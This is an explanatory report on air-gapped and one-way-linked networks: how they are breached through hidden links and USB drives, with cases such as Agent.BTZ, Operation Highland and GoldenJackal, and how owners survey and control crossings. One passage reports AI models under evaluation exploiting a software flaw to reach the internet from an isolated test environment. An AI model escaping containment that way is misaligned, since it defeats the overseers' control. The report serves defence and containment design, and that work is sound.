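# Air gaps and one-way network links: how isolated computers are breached and how much physical separation protects

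## What an air gap is and what an attacker must do to cross it

An air gap is the absence of any connection, wired or wireless, between a computer or network and all others. Armies, government offices, hospitals, banks and the operators of power and water systems use air gaps for computers they would not trust a firewall to protect. A remote attacker then has nothing to connect to. People still have to move data in and out, however, and they do so on removable media, meaning USB drives, discs and other portable storage. For example, an engineer might bring in a software update, or an analyst might take out a report. A crossing is any movement of data, a device, or a person carrying a device between the network and the outside, and most of the danger comes from crossings.

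*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) gives the usual definition, which requires that two systems have no physical connection and that data move between them only manually, under human control. Shirey's example is a room with a computer at each end and a person who carries a disk from one to the other. The definition doesn't mention wireless connections. In October 2022, a working group on the security of certificate authorities (companies that vouch for the identity of websites and hold signing keys that are valuable to attackers) discussed how to fix this, and one proposal added the words "or wirelessly". Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, worried that people would then rely on settings to rule out wireless links. Josefowitz wanted a stricter test, under which nobody could overcome the separation without physical manipulation that leaves tangible evidence,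 such as a cable that shouldn't be there.

That test is worth keeping because it excludes a laptop whose owner switched off the Wi-Fi in a menu, where software can switch it on again, but allows a laptop with no radio. Common usage is looser. *Mind The Gap* (Guri, 2024) counts a network as air-gapped if its owner has disconnected it "physically or logically", whereas Josefowitz wanted to exclude logical disconnection. This report calls a network isolated if its owner means to keep it behind an air gap or a hardware-enforced one-way link, whether or not the owner succeeds, since plenty of these networks turn out to have a forgotten modem.

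### Isolation by software and isolation by hardware

Software isolation leaves a physical path in place and relies on programs or settings to block traffic. A firewall, for example, sits between two networks and uses rules to restrict what passes. With a virtual network, an administrator configures a switch so that two groups of computers plugged into it cannot exchange data. A sandbox confines a program to one area of a computer or cluster, from which it should be unable to reach anything else.

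All of these can be good protection, but they fail when somebody finds a flaw in the software or gains access to the administrator's controls. The Australian Signals Directorate, in *CI Fortify* (2026), guidance written with American, British and Canadian agencies for operators of critical infrastructure, classes virtual networks and lists of permitted addresses as administrative controls. Operators who rely on them must also secure the equipment's management functions, since an intruder who reaches those can switch the isolation off. In a recent case from AI testing, OpenAI (2026) reported that models under evaluation had exploited an unknown flaw in the one piece of software through which they could install packages, and had reached the internet from an environment that the company described as highly isolated. Security specialists interviewed for *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation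 After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) contrasted this with a true air gap, in which the models would run on dedicated machines with no physical connection to the internet or to other systems.

The Directorate considers a network physically separate only if it shares no active equipment (switches, routers, repeaters or computing hardware) with any other network, so unplugging the internet cable is not enough. Nobody should be able to control the network's backup power from a less critical network either.

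Hardware-enforced isolation is a middle option between an air gap and a firewall. It uses a link, such as a data diode, whose hardware can carry signals in only one direction. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute, describes this hardware as "physically unable" to send anything back to the source. The link is not an air gap, because data crosses it automatically and continuously. But as with an air gap, no command or software flaw can undo the isolation, which is the property that matters most against a remote attacker. Someone would have to rewire the link in person. In the permitted direction, the link carries harmful data as readily as harmless data.

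### Who isolates networks, and what for

Some owners use an air gap to keep data secret. According to Guri, organisations may isolate personal and medical records, trade secrets, research results, financial information, biometric data such as fingerprints, government documents, and the private keys that control certificates or cryptocurrency. Guri says no specific regulation requires an air gap for any of this data, though the rules on health, payment and classified data give some organisations reason to use one. Armed forces are the classic users. Hindustan Times' *Insider threats, network air gaps, secret rooms* (2026) describes India's defence networks as air-gapped and identifies insiders as the threat they face.

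Other owners have few secrets and worry about attackers sending commands into their networks. These networks contain industrial controllers, small computers (often called PLCs) that run valves, motors and other machinery. According to NIST, engineers originally designed such systems to work without any outside connection, and businesses later linked them to office networks and cloud services to save money and gain flexibility. Because of the original design, many sensors and actuators, and the protocols they use, have no way to authenticate messages, so an intruder who reaches the right wire can forge readings or replay old ones. Much of the protection for this equipment therefore comes from keeping intruders off the wire.

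The third purpose is to keep a service running while everything around it is under attack. The Directorate's guidance addresses this purpose, which calls for a somewhat different kind of isolation. The operator must be able to cut a vital network off in a crisis and keep running it for an extended period. In the guidance's example, a fictitious electricity company first ends access for remote workers, then remote access from its own premises, then every link between the office and the plant, then the less important links to other operators' plants, and finally all remaining links. Isolation tends to fail when the vital network depends on something outside it. A control room may need the office network for logins, machine names, the correct time or backups, and stop working when the link is cut. The Directorate therefore recommends testing the isolation of all vital systems, because testing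 only some of them may miss dependencies.

Complete isolation also makes more work for staff, who have to do by hand what connected systems did automatically. An operator whose sites are spread across a region may have no way to connect them except through a telecommunications company's lines. For that case, the guidance accepts strong encryption on dedicated devices, with the carrier treated as potentially hostile. This may well be the right choice, but it leaves a physical path to the outside, and the protection depends on the encryption equipment and its configuration.

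Which failures matter depends on what the air gap is for. An infected computer that can never send anything out is a nuisance if the goal is to keep secrets, but it may be catastrophic if the goal is to keep a chemical plant running safely.

### The attacker's three tasks

Guri divides an attack on an air-gapped network into infiltration, collection and exfiltration, stages that fit theft but not sabotage. More generally, an attacker must get code into the network and make that code act usefully without live contact. If the aim is theft, the attacker must also get data out.

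The code is malware, software written to do unauthorised harm to a system or its data. Its payload is the part that does the intended damage or theft, not the part that spreads it. Guri writes that malware can get in through portable drives and discs, hardware or software tampered with at a supplier, configuration mistakes that leave a path open, and the deception of employees. A malicious file on a drive does nothing until a computer runs it. The security company ESET (2021) compared the 17 malware frameworks then known to target air-gapped networks. A framework is a set of malicious programs that work together on both sides of the gap. All 17 used USB drives to get their code running inside. In some cases a flaw in Windows ran the code without any action by the user. In others, an employee opened what looked like an ordinary document or installer, or someone with access to the machine ran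 the hidden program on purpose.

The second task is easy to underrate. On a connected network, malware can report what it finds and the attacker can send it new instructions, but an air gap cuts off this exchange. In about half of the frameworks that ESET studied, information could flow only outwards, so the attacker could not send the malware updates or commands once it was inside. Everything it would do, usually surveying the network and copying files, had to be in the code from the start. The other frameworks could receive instructions on USB drives, but most accepted only a few, such as copying files whose names match a pattern or running a particular program from the drive. Each instruction also had to wait until somebody carried a drive across.

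The third task is getting data out, and attackers have mostly used the same drives for this. The malware hides copies of files on a drive, an employee carries the drive to a connected computer, and a second program sends them out. Researchers have also demonstrated many covert channels, which let malware send data through something not meant for communication, such as fan noise or radio leakage from a cable. These channels use emanations, the radio waves, sound, light and heat that equipment gives off. In 2021 ESET knew of no publicly documented attack that had used a covert channel.

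That record is biased because security companies find new malware largely through reports that their products send back, and computers behind an air gap send none. Several of the 17 frameworks ran for years before anyone exposed them, and three are known only from leaked documents. The record is therefore good evidence that attackers can cross an air gap using drives, but weaker evidence that no other method works. Theft of this kind has not stopped. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes an espionage group that used tools built for air-gapped systems against a South Asian embassy in Belarus from at least August 2019, and another capable toolset against a government body in a European Union country between May 2022 and March 2024.

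Sabotage needs only the first two tasks, because malware that wipes disks or drives a motor too fast doesn't have to send anything out. Measures that only stop data from leaving therefore do little to protect against it. The second task is demanding, though, because the payload has to find the right machine and manipulate it correctly without outside guidance, as Stuxnet did at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. The attacker needs detailed knowledge of the target beforehand and may have to steal it.

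### An attacker with more intelligence and no more access

This report considers an attacker who is more intelligent than any human but has no more physical access than an ordinary hacker in another country. Official advice does not describe an attacker this capable, but the Australian Signals Directorate's *New advice to help organisations isolate their vital OT and enabling systems* already names advanced AI among the developments that are making malicious actors more capable.

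A more intelligent attacker would be better at tasks that depend on finding things out, planning ahead or persuading people. It could discover flaws that a program's makers never noticed, which threatens every form of software isolation. It could infer a network's layout from job advertisements and purchase records, or write to an employee in a supplier's exact style. It could also build more judgment into malware beforehand, so that the malware needs to contact the attacker for instructions less often. However, these abilities do not create a physical connection where none exists.

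Access can be direct or borrowed. An attacker has direct access when they or their equipment are in the building, or close enough to pick up emanations from it. The assumed attacker has no direct access. Borrowed access comes through someone or something that can already get in, such as an employee, a supplier, a technician's laptop or a drive. Some of these people are insiders in NIST's sense, who hold authorisation and use it in ways that the owner has not approved. Many others have done nothing wrong and do not know what they are carrying. In ESET's cases, most of the frameworks used an unsuspecting employee as a courier, while a few seem to have depended on an operator or collaborator on site.

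Hiring a burglar is also a way of borrowing access. However good the instructions, the burglar has ordinary human abilities, and locks and cameras work on them as they would on anyone else. An air gap therefore forces this attacker to get a person or a delivery to bring something across, instead of defeating software, where superior intelligence helps directly. Intelligence still helps, but it has to work through people and objects that the defender can watch, search and limit.

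### An invented laboratory

Later calculations use an invented laboratory as an example. Its isolated network has 60 computers and holds 1 terabyte of confidential files, which is a trillion bytes or 8 trillion bits. Each month the staff make 30 transfers in and 5 out, at first all on removable media. That makes 35 crossings a month, or 420 a year.

A saboteur needs one of the 360 yearly inbound transfers to carry working code. A thief who wants to direct the malware from outside also needs the outbound transfers. There are 5 of these a month, so the malware can send data out at most 5 times a month, and the thief can respond to it no more often than that. Over a live connection, the same exchanges might take seconds. The transfers also limit how much the thief can steal. If each outbound transfer can hide 100 megabytes, 500 megabytes leave each month and the whole terabyte would take 2,000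 months, or about 167 years, though a file of passwords would fit in the first transfer.

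## Checking that the network is really isolated

A thief would need 167 years to remove a terabyte from the invented laboratory only if staff had to carry all the data out. Suppose instead that someone once connected the laboratory to the office network by cable, and that the link carries 1 megabit per second, which is slow for a modern office. The terabyte, which is 8 trillion bits, would then take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, and the thief could control the malware in real time. Rules about drives do little to protect a network that an attacker can reach by cable, so the owner's first job is to look for links that nobody recorded.

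These links rarely look like an internet cable. An administrator who looks after both networks may connect one computer to both through two network cards. Staff may log in to both networks through the same server so that they need only one password. An update server may fetch patches from the internet through one port and send them to the isolated network through another. The two networks may also save files to the same storage system. A supplier may have installed a modem years ago to diagnose a machine remotely. Laptops and printers come with wireless adapters. Many servers also contain a management controller, a small second computer that lets an administrator restart the server or reinstall its software remotely. If somebody plugs the controller's network port into the office network, an intruder there may be able to take over the server.

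Somebody had a sensible reason for most of these links, and that person may have left. The network diagram still shows two separate boxes.

### How often owners are wrong

The best-known figures come from Sean McGurk, who directed a cybersecurity centre at the US Department of Homeland Security. In May 2011 he told a congressional hearing that, in hundreds of assessments at private companies, assessors had never found the network that runs the machinery separated from the office network (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, *Cybersecurity*, 2011). They found 11 direct connections between the two on average, and up to 250 in extreme cases.

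These figures are 15 years old, and they don't measure hidden links. Companies volunteered for the assessments, some because they already had an intruder, and McGurk did not say how many had believed their networks were separate. The owners presumably knew about some of the 11 connections. Still, a surveyor who finds one unrecorded link has good reason to keep looking.

South Korea's armed forces were breached through such a link even though they had a rule against them. They keep a military intranet separate from the network they use for the internet, and in September 2016 hackers got from one to the other. Choi's *Government Loses Lawsuit Against Domestic Companies* describes the route as reconstructed by military prosecutors, who presumed that the hackers were North Korean. The hackers first broke into the company that supplied the forces' antivirus software and studied its certificates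 and source code. They then entered the defence ministry's antivirus relay server on the internet side. The two networks met at the data centre that combines information from the army, navy and air force, and the hackers used that connection to spread malware to servers and PCs on the intranet. According to Business Insider, a single computer plugged into both networks made the breach possible.

The early assurances were wrong. In October 2016 Kim Jin-pyo, a member of the South Korean parliament's defence committee, thought the hackers had taken nothing from the intranet because the server they attacked was not directly connected to it, according to Security Affairs' *South Korea's military cyber command was hacked last month*. By 7 December, 3,200 computers were known to be infected, 700 of them linked to the intranet, and Arab Times reported that the malware had also affected the defence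 minister's computer. In October 2017 officials confirmed that the hackers had taken more than 200 gigabytes of data, including American and South Korean war plans, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of South Korean government computers (2016)*.

The ministry blamed "administrative carelessness and violation of regulation", as quoted by Softpedia. The government also sued the antivirus supplier and the contractor that had built the network for 5 billion won (about 4 million dollars), alleging that they had connected the two networks instead of separating them. A Seoul court ruled against the government in August 2020. An owner who relies on a contractor's word that two networks are separate may thus bear the whole loss if the contractor is wrong. *군보안상 해킹대응방안에 관한 연구* (김 and 박, 2017), a study of countermeasures to hacking in military security published the year after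 the breach, urged the forces to stop trusting the internal network blindly and to tighten control over contractors and over every point where that network connects to the internet. One of its two authors worked at army headquarters.

### Operation Highland

In June 2026 the incident-response company Sygnia published an investigation called Operation Highland. A group that Sygnia calls Velvet Ant and links to China had spied for nearly ten years on a large, unnamed organisation that runs critical infrastructure. The intruders targeted a network segment with no direct internet connection and reached it in stages.

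The attackers began with the organisation's internet-facing servers. Help Net Security's *China-linked spies backdoored authentication stack to stay hidden for years* notes that Sygnia's report does not explain how they got in. They installed a modified version of a public networking tool on these servers. It connected out to a relay and gave them an encrypted remote command line. They added a second program that forwarded their traffic to internal machines. This program posed as an ordinary file-sharing service and used a different file name and port on each machine, according to Toulas (2026) in *Chinese hackers hijack auth flow, spy on isolated network for a decade*.

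The intruders then reached the segment through a public web server. They changed its settings so that it passed specially written requests to a back-end server they also controlled. The back-end server passed each request to a program the intruders had named "uptime", after a harmless Linux command. That program opened a remote session on a machine inside the segment using SSH, the standard tool for administering Linux computers over a network. The intruders could now run commands in the segment from the internet by sending what looked like web traffic.

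Once inside, the intruders replaced a standard Linux login module with versions that accepted a secret password, and some versions also recorded the names and passwords of real users. Sygnia found nine variants, each built in a separate environment. The intruders also replaced the SSH programs with versions that captured passwords and every command administrators typed, and they added their own keys to the lists of keys accepted for login. Changing all the passwords would not have removed the intruders, and removing one of these three mechanisms would have left the other two. Mitchell (2026), in *Sygnia uncovers Velvet Ant breach dating back to 2016*, reports that logs kept by an older version of the altered programs helped Sygnia date the activity to 2016. Any backup made since then may also contain the altered programs.

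Isolation made the clean-up harder because most machines in the segment had no internet access and could not download clean replacements. The machines also ran several versions of Linux, and each version needed a matching replacement. A wrong replacement could have locked the administrators out of a working plant, so Sygnia built a laboratory to rehearse the repair before changing the real machines.

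By the strict definition, the segment was not air-gapped, although Muncaster (2026) calls it that in *AI Autopsy*. Toulas puts the term in quotation marks. An SSH session needs a network path that carries data both ways, and the back-end server had one into the segment. The intruders added software at both ends of this path, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that they laid a cable or sent anyone into the building. Sygnia wrote that the intruders never needed a direct connection to the segment. That is true of their own computers, but they could still reach the segment through the server. The owner may have known about the path and considered it safe because it did not lead straight to the internet.

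Highland is therefore strong evidence against treating "no direct internet access" as isolation. It is not a case of anyone defeating an air gap.

### Cases in which separation reportedly held

Infections on the outer network do not always spread inwards. In 2019 malware infected a computer at the Kudankulam nuclear plant in southern India. The operator, the Nuclear Power Corporation of India, said that the computer was on an internet-connected administrative network, isolated from the critical internal one, and that plant systems were unaffected. That may well be right, but the evidence is the operator's own statement, and the plant had denied any infection a day earlier. In May 2016, four months before the intranet breach, a South Korean official gave a similar reassurance after hackers attacked the air force's website. The official, quoted by The Korea Times (2016), said a leak of military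 information was impossible because the site was separate from internal networks.

A smaller South Korean case offers slightly better evidence, because investigators also examined a system on the internal network. On the evening of 5 January 2021, a computer in a network-management system on the external network tried to contact an address in Bulgaria, and a security centre sent a warning the next morning. The internal network had a separate management system, and investigators compared the programs running on the two. *사이버보안 사건으로부터 배운 교훈* ("Lessons learned from a cybersecurity incident"; 이, 2021), a conference talk from the country's nuclear non-proliferation institute, describes the internal system as sound. The comparison covered only one internal system, and finding it clean doesn't prove that no path led to it.

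### The survey, step by step

A survey should start with a physical inspection of the equipment. Malware can falsify the list of network cards that a computer displays, but it cannot hide a cable plugged into the back of the machine.

The surveyors first make an inventory by walking through the rooms, since purchase records leave out whatever people brought in themselves. Besides computers, they list printers, cameras, telephones, backup power supplies and the controllers for doors and heating. For each device they note every port and radio, and where it gets its logins, updates, backups and the correct time. If any of these come from a machine outside the network, they have found a link before tracing any cables. Telephone bills can also reveal a modem line, because somebody usually pays for it. An inventory misses what is out of sight, such as a mobile-data modem inside a supplier's sealed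 cabinet.

Next, they follow every cable to both ends, including telephone lines, optical fibres and the serial cables of older machinery. This finds a computer with two network cards or a management port plugged into the wrong switch, but not links inside equipment. If one physical server runs virtual machines for both networks, or one switch carries both and only its settings keep them apart, the cabling can still match the diagram. In July 2025 Sygnia reported that another group, Fire Ant, had used virtualisation and network equipment to get into systems thought to be isolated. The Australian Signals Directorate's rule against sharing active equipment deals with this, and surveyors can check most of it by looking at each switch and server.

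For the radio survey, someone carries receivers for Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and mobile-phone frequencies through the rooms and tries to match each transmitter to a device on the inventory. Signals from neighbours' phones and networks make the matching harder. Some receivers should stay for several days, because a modem may transmit only once a week, when it contacts its maker. The survey also misses any radio that is off, so removing the radios, or buying equipment that never had them, is safer than relying on the survey to find them.

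Then the testers connect their own computer to the isolated network and try to reach the office network and the internet, and afterwards they try to get in from each of those. They only listen at first around old industrial controllers, since an aggressive scan can crash the equipment. If the owner has fitted a data diode, they should see traffic only in the permitted direction. They should also unplug every link they know about and watch the network for a while. If fresh data from outside still arrives, they have missed a link.

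A failed attempt to reach the network is weak evidence that it is isolated. A supplier's line may be open for only an hour a month, so a test at any other time would miss it. At Highland, an ordinary scan from the internet would probably have found nothing, because the path opened only to specially written requests that passed through two servers. Jared Atkinson, of the security company SpecterOps, told Muncaster that the question is whether an attacker can eventually reach a system by some path, however indirect. Testers should start from each neighbouring machine in turn, with administrator rights, as if an attacker had already taken it over.

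Finally, the owner repeats the relevant steps after each change, such as a new machine, a repair, a software upgrade or a contractor's visit. A full survey at fixed intervals is still necessary, because people don't report changes they think are too small to matter. Someone other than the team that built the network should do the survey.

Even a good survey is likely to miss some links. Suppose the laboratory has 11 unrecorded links, McGurk's average, and a survey has a 90% chance of finding each one. The chance of finding all 11 is 0.9^11, or about 31%, and on average 1.1 links remain undetected. A second survey of the same quality would raise the chance of finding them all to about 90% if its misses were independent of the first survey's. They usually aren't, since both teams may trust the same diagram or lack the key to the same cabinet, so the second survey should use different people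 and methods.

A more intelligent attacker would make better use of any remaining link. Velvet Ant put a great deal of human effort into reconnaissance and concealment over ten years. Rob Hughes, RSA's security chief, told Muncaster that AI can shorten such work and reduce the skill it requires.

### What a hidden link looks like in logs

Between surveys, staff can check logs for signs that someone has added a link. Programs on an isolated network constantly try to reach the outside to find updates, look up names or check the time. These attempts should fail, so a success is a warning sign. For example, an antivirus program might have newer definitions than the last ones staff carried in, or a lookup of a public website might return an answer from outside. A login from a machine that is not on the inventory is another warning sign.

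The neighbouring networks need the same attention. At Highland, the warning signs would have been a web server keeping an encrypted connection open to an unfamiliar address, requests for a page that the website did not have, and a back-end server starting remote sessions in the segment when no administrator was working there.

Inside the segment, the logs would have helped much less. The altered login programs produced no unusual entries and had a hidden switch that stopped them from logging the intruders' sessions. Owners should therefore record network traffic on separate equipment, where an intruder on the servers cannot edit the records. The Hacker News also advises them to compare login programs regularly with known good copies. After a breach, it advises removing the altered programs before changing any passwords, because otherwise the intruders collect the new ones too.

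## Controlling drives that carry malware across the gap

Even if the laboratory's owner found and removed every hidden link, staff would still carry data in 30 times a month and out 5 times, and any of those transfers could bring malware. The best-known example is Agent.BTZ, which reached classified US military networks in 2008 on ordinary USB drives.

### Agent.BTZ

Agent.BTZ was a worm, malware that copies itself from one computer to another. An infected computer put a copy on every USB drive plugged into it. At the time, Windows had a feature called autorun, which started a program on a drive as soon as someone plugged it in, so plugging an infected drive into another computer ran the worm and infected that computer too.

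The worm also left a file on each drive containing a description of the computer and a log of the worm's activity there. The security company Kaspersky, which analysed the worm in 2014, describes this file as a container for data that the worm could not send directly over the internet. If the drive was later plugged into another infected computer, the worm there copied the file. Red October, a separate espionage operation, had a tool, built in 2010 or 2011, that searched drives for these files, perhaps to pick up what Agent.BTZ had collected years earlier.

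In June 2008 the worm appeared on the military computers of a NATO government. Four months later, analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) noticed a program inside SIPRNet, a network for secret material, trying to contact an outside computer. The worm had also infected JWICS, which carries top-secret intelligence. *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (Nakashima, 2011), based on interviews with two dozen officials and others who knew of the operation, describes such networks as typically air-gapped. *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) says instead that both had "the thinnest of connections" to the public internet. If so, they were not strictly air-gapped, but the worm could get in without those connections.

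Nobody knows which drive first brought in the malware. Investigators collected thousands of drives, many of them infected, and gave up looking. Officials told Nakashima that someone in Afghanistan had probably used a drive at an internet café and then in a classified machine. William Lynn, then US deputy secretary of defense, said the breach began at a base in the Middle East, where someone put an infected drive into a military laptop. He later said that someone had been using a drive to move data from the unclassified network to the classified one, according to the Pentagon's news report *Lynn: Cyberwarfare Extends Scope of Conflict*. In a popular version of the story, a spy left the drive in a car park, but Kaspersky could not say whether that was accurate.

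The military called its clean-up Operation Buckshot Yankee. Since the worm kept sending requests for instructions, the NSA team built a program that answered with an order to shut down. They tested it on a server they had trucked to another agency's office. Technicians still had to take infected computers offline one at a time, clean them and reformat their disks. The effort took nearly 14 months, with interruptions. General Kevin Chilton, who headed US Strategic Command, asked how many computers were on the network and how they were configured, but still had no answer more than a month later.

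### A spy operation or a stray worm

*Defending a New Domain* (Lynn, 2010) called the infection the most significant breach of US military computers ever and said a foreign intelligence agency had placed the code on the drive. Some of the people who cleaned up the infection doubted this. One officer told Shachtman that Russian hackers had used the code before, but that the source "was never clear" after months of forensic work. Agent.BTZ was a variant of an older worm that the security company Symantec had rated a very low risk in 2007, and Shachtman asked why a spy service would choose something so weak.

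Lynn replied that the worm was tied to a foreign intelligence service, but declined to give his evidence. He conceded that it was not the most capable threat, but argued that a breach by such a modest program showed how badly the military needed a new approach. The officials Nakashima interviewed were divided too. Some had no doubt that its makers had aimed it at the Defense Department, while others suspected organised criminals, or Russian involvement at only one stage of its development. Russia called the allegation groundless.

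The public evidence doesn't settle who was responsible. For someone judging an isolated network, the insiders' version is arguably more worrying, because it means that a common worm reached top-secret computers without anyone directing it there. There is more agreement about the damage. Lynn wrote that data "could be transferred" to foreign servers, and officials later said they had found no evidence that the worm had contacted its controllers or delivered any secret documents. Dealing with the infection still took more than a year of work.

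### The ban and what replaced it

Strategic Command banned removable storage on 14 November 2008. The Army's version of the ban also covered external hard drives and digital cameras, according to Nextgov's *Defense bans use of removable storage devices* (2008). Officers in the field objected because many used drives to download combat imagery and share reports.

On 12 February 2010 the command allowed drives again for essential operations. *Military officials ease thumb drive, flash media bans* (Garamone, 2010) lists the conditions. Staff could use only drives that the government had bought and inventoried, and could not plug them into outside computers without authorisation. Units received kits for scanning and filtering, and auditors would check users and drives at random. The Air Force kept its ban until it had written its own rules, according to *Thumb drives/flash media still prohibited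 on Air Force network* (Hoggatt, 2010). That December an Air Force general again stopped all transfers on removable media from SIPRNet machines, this time because insiders were using the media to take data out, according to Neowin's *US Air Force bans removeable media*.

### What ESET found in 17 frameworks

Agent.BTZ is one of the 17 malware frameworks that ESET compared in 2021. ESET included only frameworks that set up a hidden offline channel between an air-gapped system and the attacker, either in both directions or only outwards. This rule excludes a worm that enters by accident and sends nothing back, and a program that only wipes disks. ESET found that all 17 frameworks were built for espionage, with sabotage as a secondary purpose in at least one, but this result follows partly from the rule.

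Most of the frameworks were "connected", meaning they worked through an infected computer with an internet connection, so the attacker could run the whole operation from another country. The rarer "offline" frameworks used no such computer and seem to have relied on someone on site to prepare the drive and collect the results, so an attacker without physical access would have to recruit somebody.

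All 17 frameworks relied on USB drives and ran on Windows. ESET found no actual or suspected use of a covert channel in any of them, but the sample is small and not random. Even a random sample of 17 with no cases would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with covert channels in up to about 16% of all such attacks.

### How a drive becomes a postal service

In its 2019 attack on the embassy in Belarus, GoldenJackal used a drive to pass data slowly back and forth across the air gap. ESET's reconstruction centers on a program it named GoldenDealer, which ran on both sides of the gap.

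An employee plugs a drive into an infected computer that has internet access, and the GoldenDealer malware copies itself onto the drive, probably disguised as a folder. Later the employee plugs the drive into an isolated computer and clicks on the folder. This starts GoldenDealer, which writes a description of the isolated computer onto the drive, including its users and installed programs. When the drive returns to the connected computer, GoldenDealer sends the description to the attackers' server, which sends back programs chosen for the isolated computer. The next time the drive is plugged into the isolated computer, those programs run without another click because GoldenDealer is already active there.

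The attackers thus need three crossings (in, out and in again) before the isolated machine can run a program they chose for it. At the invented laboratory, each reply might take about a week. GoldenDealer exchanges programs only through a drive that has been in both a connected computer and an isolated one, so the exchange would fail if inbound drives never came back out.

ESET inferred parts of this reconstruction. It never observed the worm that first spread GoldenDealer or the component that must have copied files from the isolated computer to the drive, and it could not trace how the group broke into the connected computers.

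GoldenJackal used different tools in its later attacks on a European government body, including one that watched for drives connected to an infected computer and copied recent documents from them. A later version also took any file whose name contained a word such as "pass", "login" or "key". A tool like this can steal a report from an isolated network without infecting that network, if an employee carries the report out on a drive and connects it to an infected computer. Encrypting files before they leave the isolated network, and decrypting them only on a trusted machine, protects against this.

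In December 2025 the security company Zscaler discovered a campaign that uses drives in a similar way, run by APT37, a North Korean state-backed group also known as ScarCruft. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes two of the group's programs. The first, THUMBSBD, uses a hidden folder on the drive to carry commands to isolated computers and bring back the results. It labels a command with the identity of its target computer, so one drive can serve several machines. The second, VIRUSTASK, infects new computers. It hides the files on a drive and replaces them with shortcuts that have the same names, so an employee who opens what looks like their own document starts the malware.

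Park names no isolated network that the group breached. The malware installed an empty version of a file that VIRUSTASK needs to infect a new machine, and Park thinks the attackers fill it later. The campaign is good evidence that APT37 wants to cross air gaps and has the tools, but not that it has succeeded.

Both later cases fit ESET's generalisations, since the groups spied, used USB drives, attacked Windows and did not use covert channels. Linux computers could also be attacked. MITRE's *Exfiltration Over Physical Medium* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, lists theft by USB as possible on Linux and macOS as well as Windows. The intruders in Operation Highland wrote many Linux tools for a segment they could reach by network, so some attackers have the skill. A more intelligent attacker could probably adapt a framework to another operating system without much trouble.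 Replacing the drives would be harder, because the attacker still needs something that people carry in.

### Controls on ports, drives and discs

A permanent ban on portable drives is rarely practical. NIST's *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (2025) gives two examples of their use, updating a device's firmware on an isolated network and copying logs off it for diagnosis elsewhere. ESET recommends restricting USB use as much as possible and closely monitoring the rest, according to Dark Reading's *USB Devices the Common Denominator in All Attacks on Air-Gapped Systems*.

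The laboratory could start by keeping one computer for imports and one for exports, and closing the USB ports on the other 58 so that employees can't plug a drive into the nearest machine. An administrator, or malware with an administrator's rights, can reopen ports closed by a software setting, but a blocked or removed connector stays closed until someone physically restores it. Keyboards and mice may still need a port, and malware that enters through the import computer can still spread over the internal network.

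Owners should also turn off autorun, which would have stopped Agent.BTZ from starting by itself. More than three-quarters of the frameworks in ESET's study used either autorun or malicious shortcut files. Microsoft had fixed over ten critical flaws in shortcut handling within a decade, but each fix reaches an isolated computer only when somebody carries it in. Neither turning off autorun nor installing these fixes helps when an employee clicks on a program disguised as a folder. To block this, the owner can set the computers to run only programs on an approved list. The list should leave out general-purpose tools that staff don't need, because APT37 runs its malware through a genuine copy of the software for the programming language Ruby.

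Registration controls which drives staff may use. The import computer checks each drive's identity against a list and rejects any drive that isn't on it, which keeps out personal drives and gifts from conferences. The check doesn't stop a registered drive that somebody has used in an infected computer, and an attacker may be able to make a drive that imitates a registered one. The Pentagon's rule against plugging official drives into outside computers was therefore at least as important as its inventory. The laboratory could also keep separate drives for bringing files in and taking them out, which would break an exchange like GoldenDealer's.

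A scanning station is a separate computer that checks a drive before someone plugs it into an isolated computer. It catches known malware well. Agent.BTZ had circulated for months before the NSA found it on SIPRNet, so a station with an up-to-date scanner might well have stopped it. Scanning is less reliable against new malware. GoldenDealer was in use by August 2019, but ESET first described it publicly in 2024. A more intelligent attacker could write new malware for each target and test it against the scanners on the market, so an owner should not count on scanning to stop one.

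The station gives more protection if staff use it to copy only the files they need onto a clean medium, instead of scanning the drive and passing it on. GoldenJackal and APT37 both kept their messages in hidden folders, which would not be copied. The station should also block shortcut files, since the shortcut that starts APT37's infection contains all the code for its first stage. Malware inside a document that somebody needs would still get through. Because an infected station can infect every drive it handles, staff should restore it to a known clean state after each use.

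A computer can read a finished write-once disc but cannot add anything to it, so malware inside the computer cannot put stolen files on the disc that brought it. Australian government rules, set out in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for media* (2025), require write-once media for manual transfers between networks with different security levels, unless the receiving system can guarantee read-only access. If staff use rewritable media, they must wipe them after every transfer. The rules also forbid reclassifying flash memory that has held secret or top-secret data, even after wiping. Discs are slower and hold less than drives, but their protection against writing doesn't depend on outwitting an attacker. They don't stop a harmful file that was already on the disc when it was inserted. An infected computer can also hide data among the files that an employee is about to burn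 to a disc for transfer out.

Logs let the owner reconstruct what happened, though they don't stop an infection. The Pentagon had no record that could lead it to the first infected drive. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for data transfers* (2026) covers manual and gateway transfers, and calls for written procedures so that staff handle them consistently. It specifies that staff must log every import and export, check part of the log at least monthly, and check all of it for secret and top-secret systems. A log entry reading only "quarterly report, one drive" would miss a hidden folder. The entry should list every file on the medium, with its size and a digital fingerprint, and a second person should compare the list with what arrives. At ten minutes per crossing, this would take about six hours a month for the laboratory's 35 crossings.

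### Reducing the number of transfers

Suppose each inbound transfer has a 0.1% chance of bringing in working malware. This figure is invented, and no published data would justify a precise one. If the transfers are independent, the chance that all 360 transfers in a year are clean is 0.999^360, or about 70%. The laboratory therefore has about a 30% chance of at least one infection in a year, and an 83% chance over five years. The table shows how the yearly chance falls with fewer transfers, and with controls that make each transfer ten times safer.

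| Inbound transfers a year | Yearly chance at 0.1% each | Yearly chance at 0.01% each |
|---|---|---|
| 360 | 30.2% | 3.5% |
| 180 | 16.5% | 1.8% |
| 60 | 5.8% | 0.6% |
| 12 | 1.2% | 0.1% |

To keep the yearly chance below 1% without making each transfer safer, the laboratory could make only 10 transfers a year.

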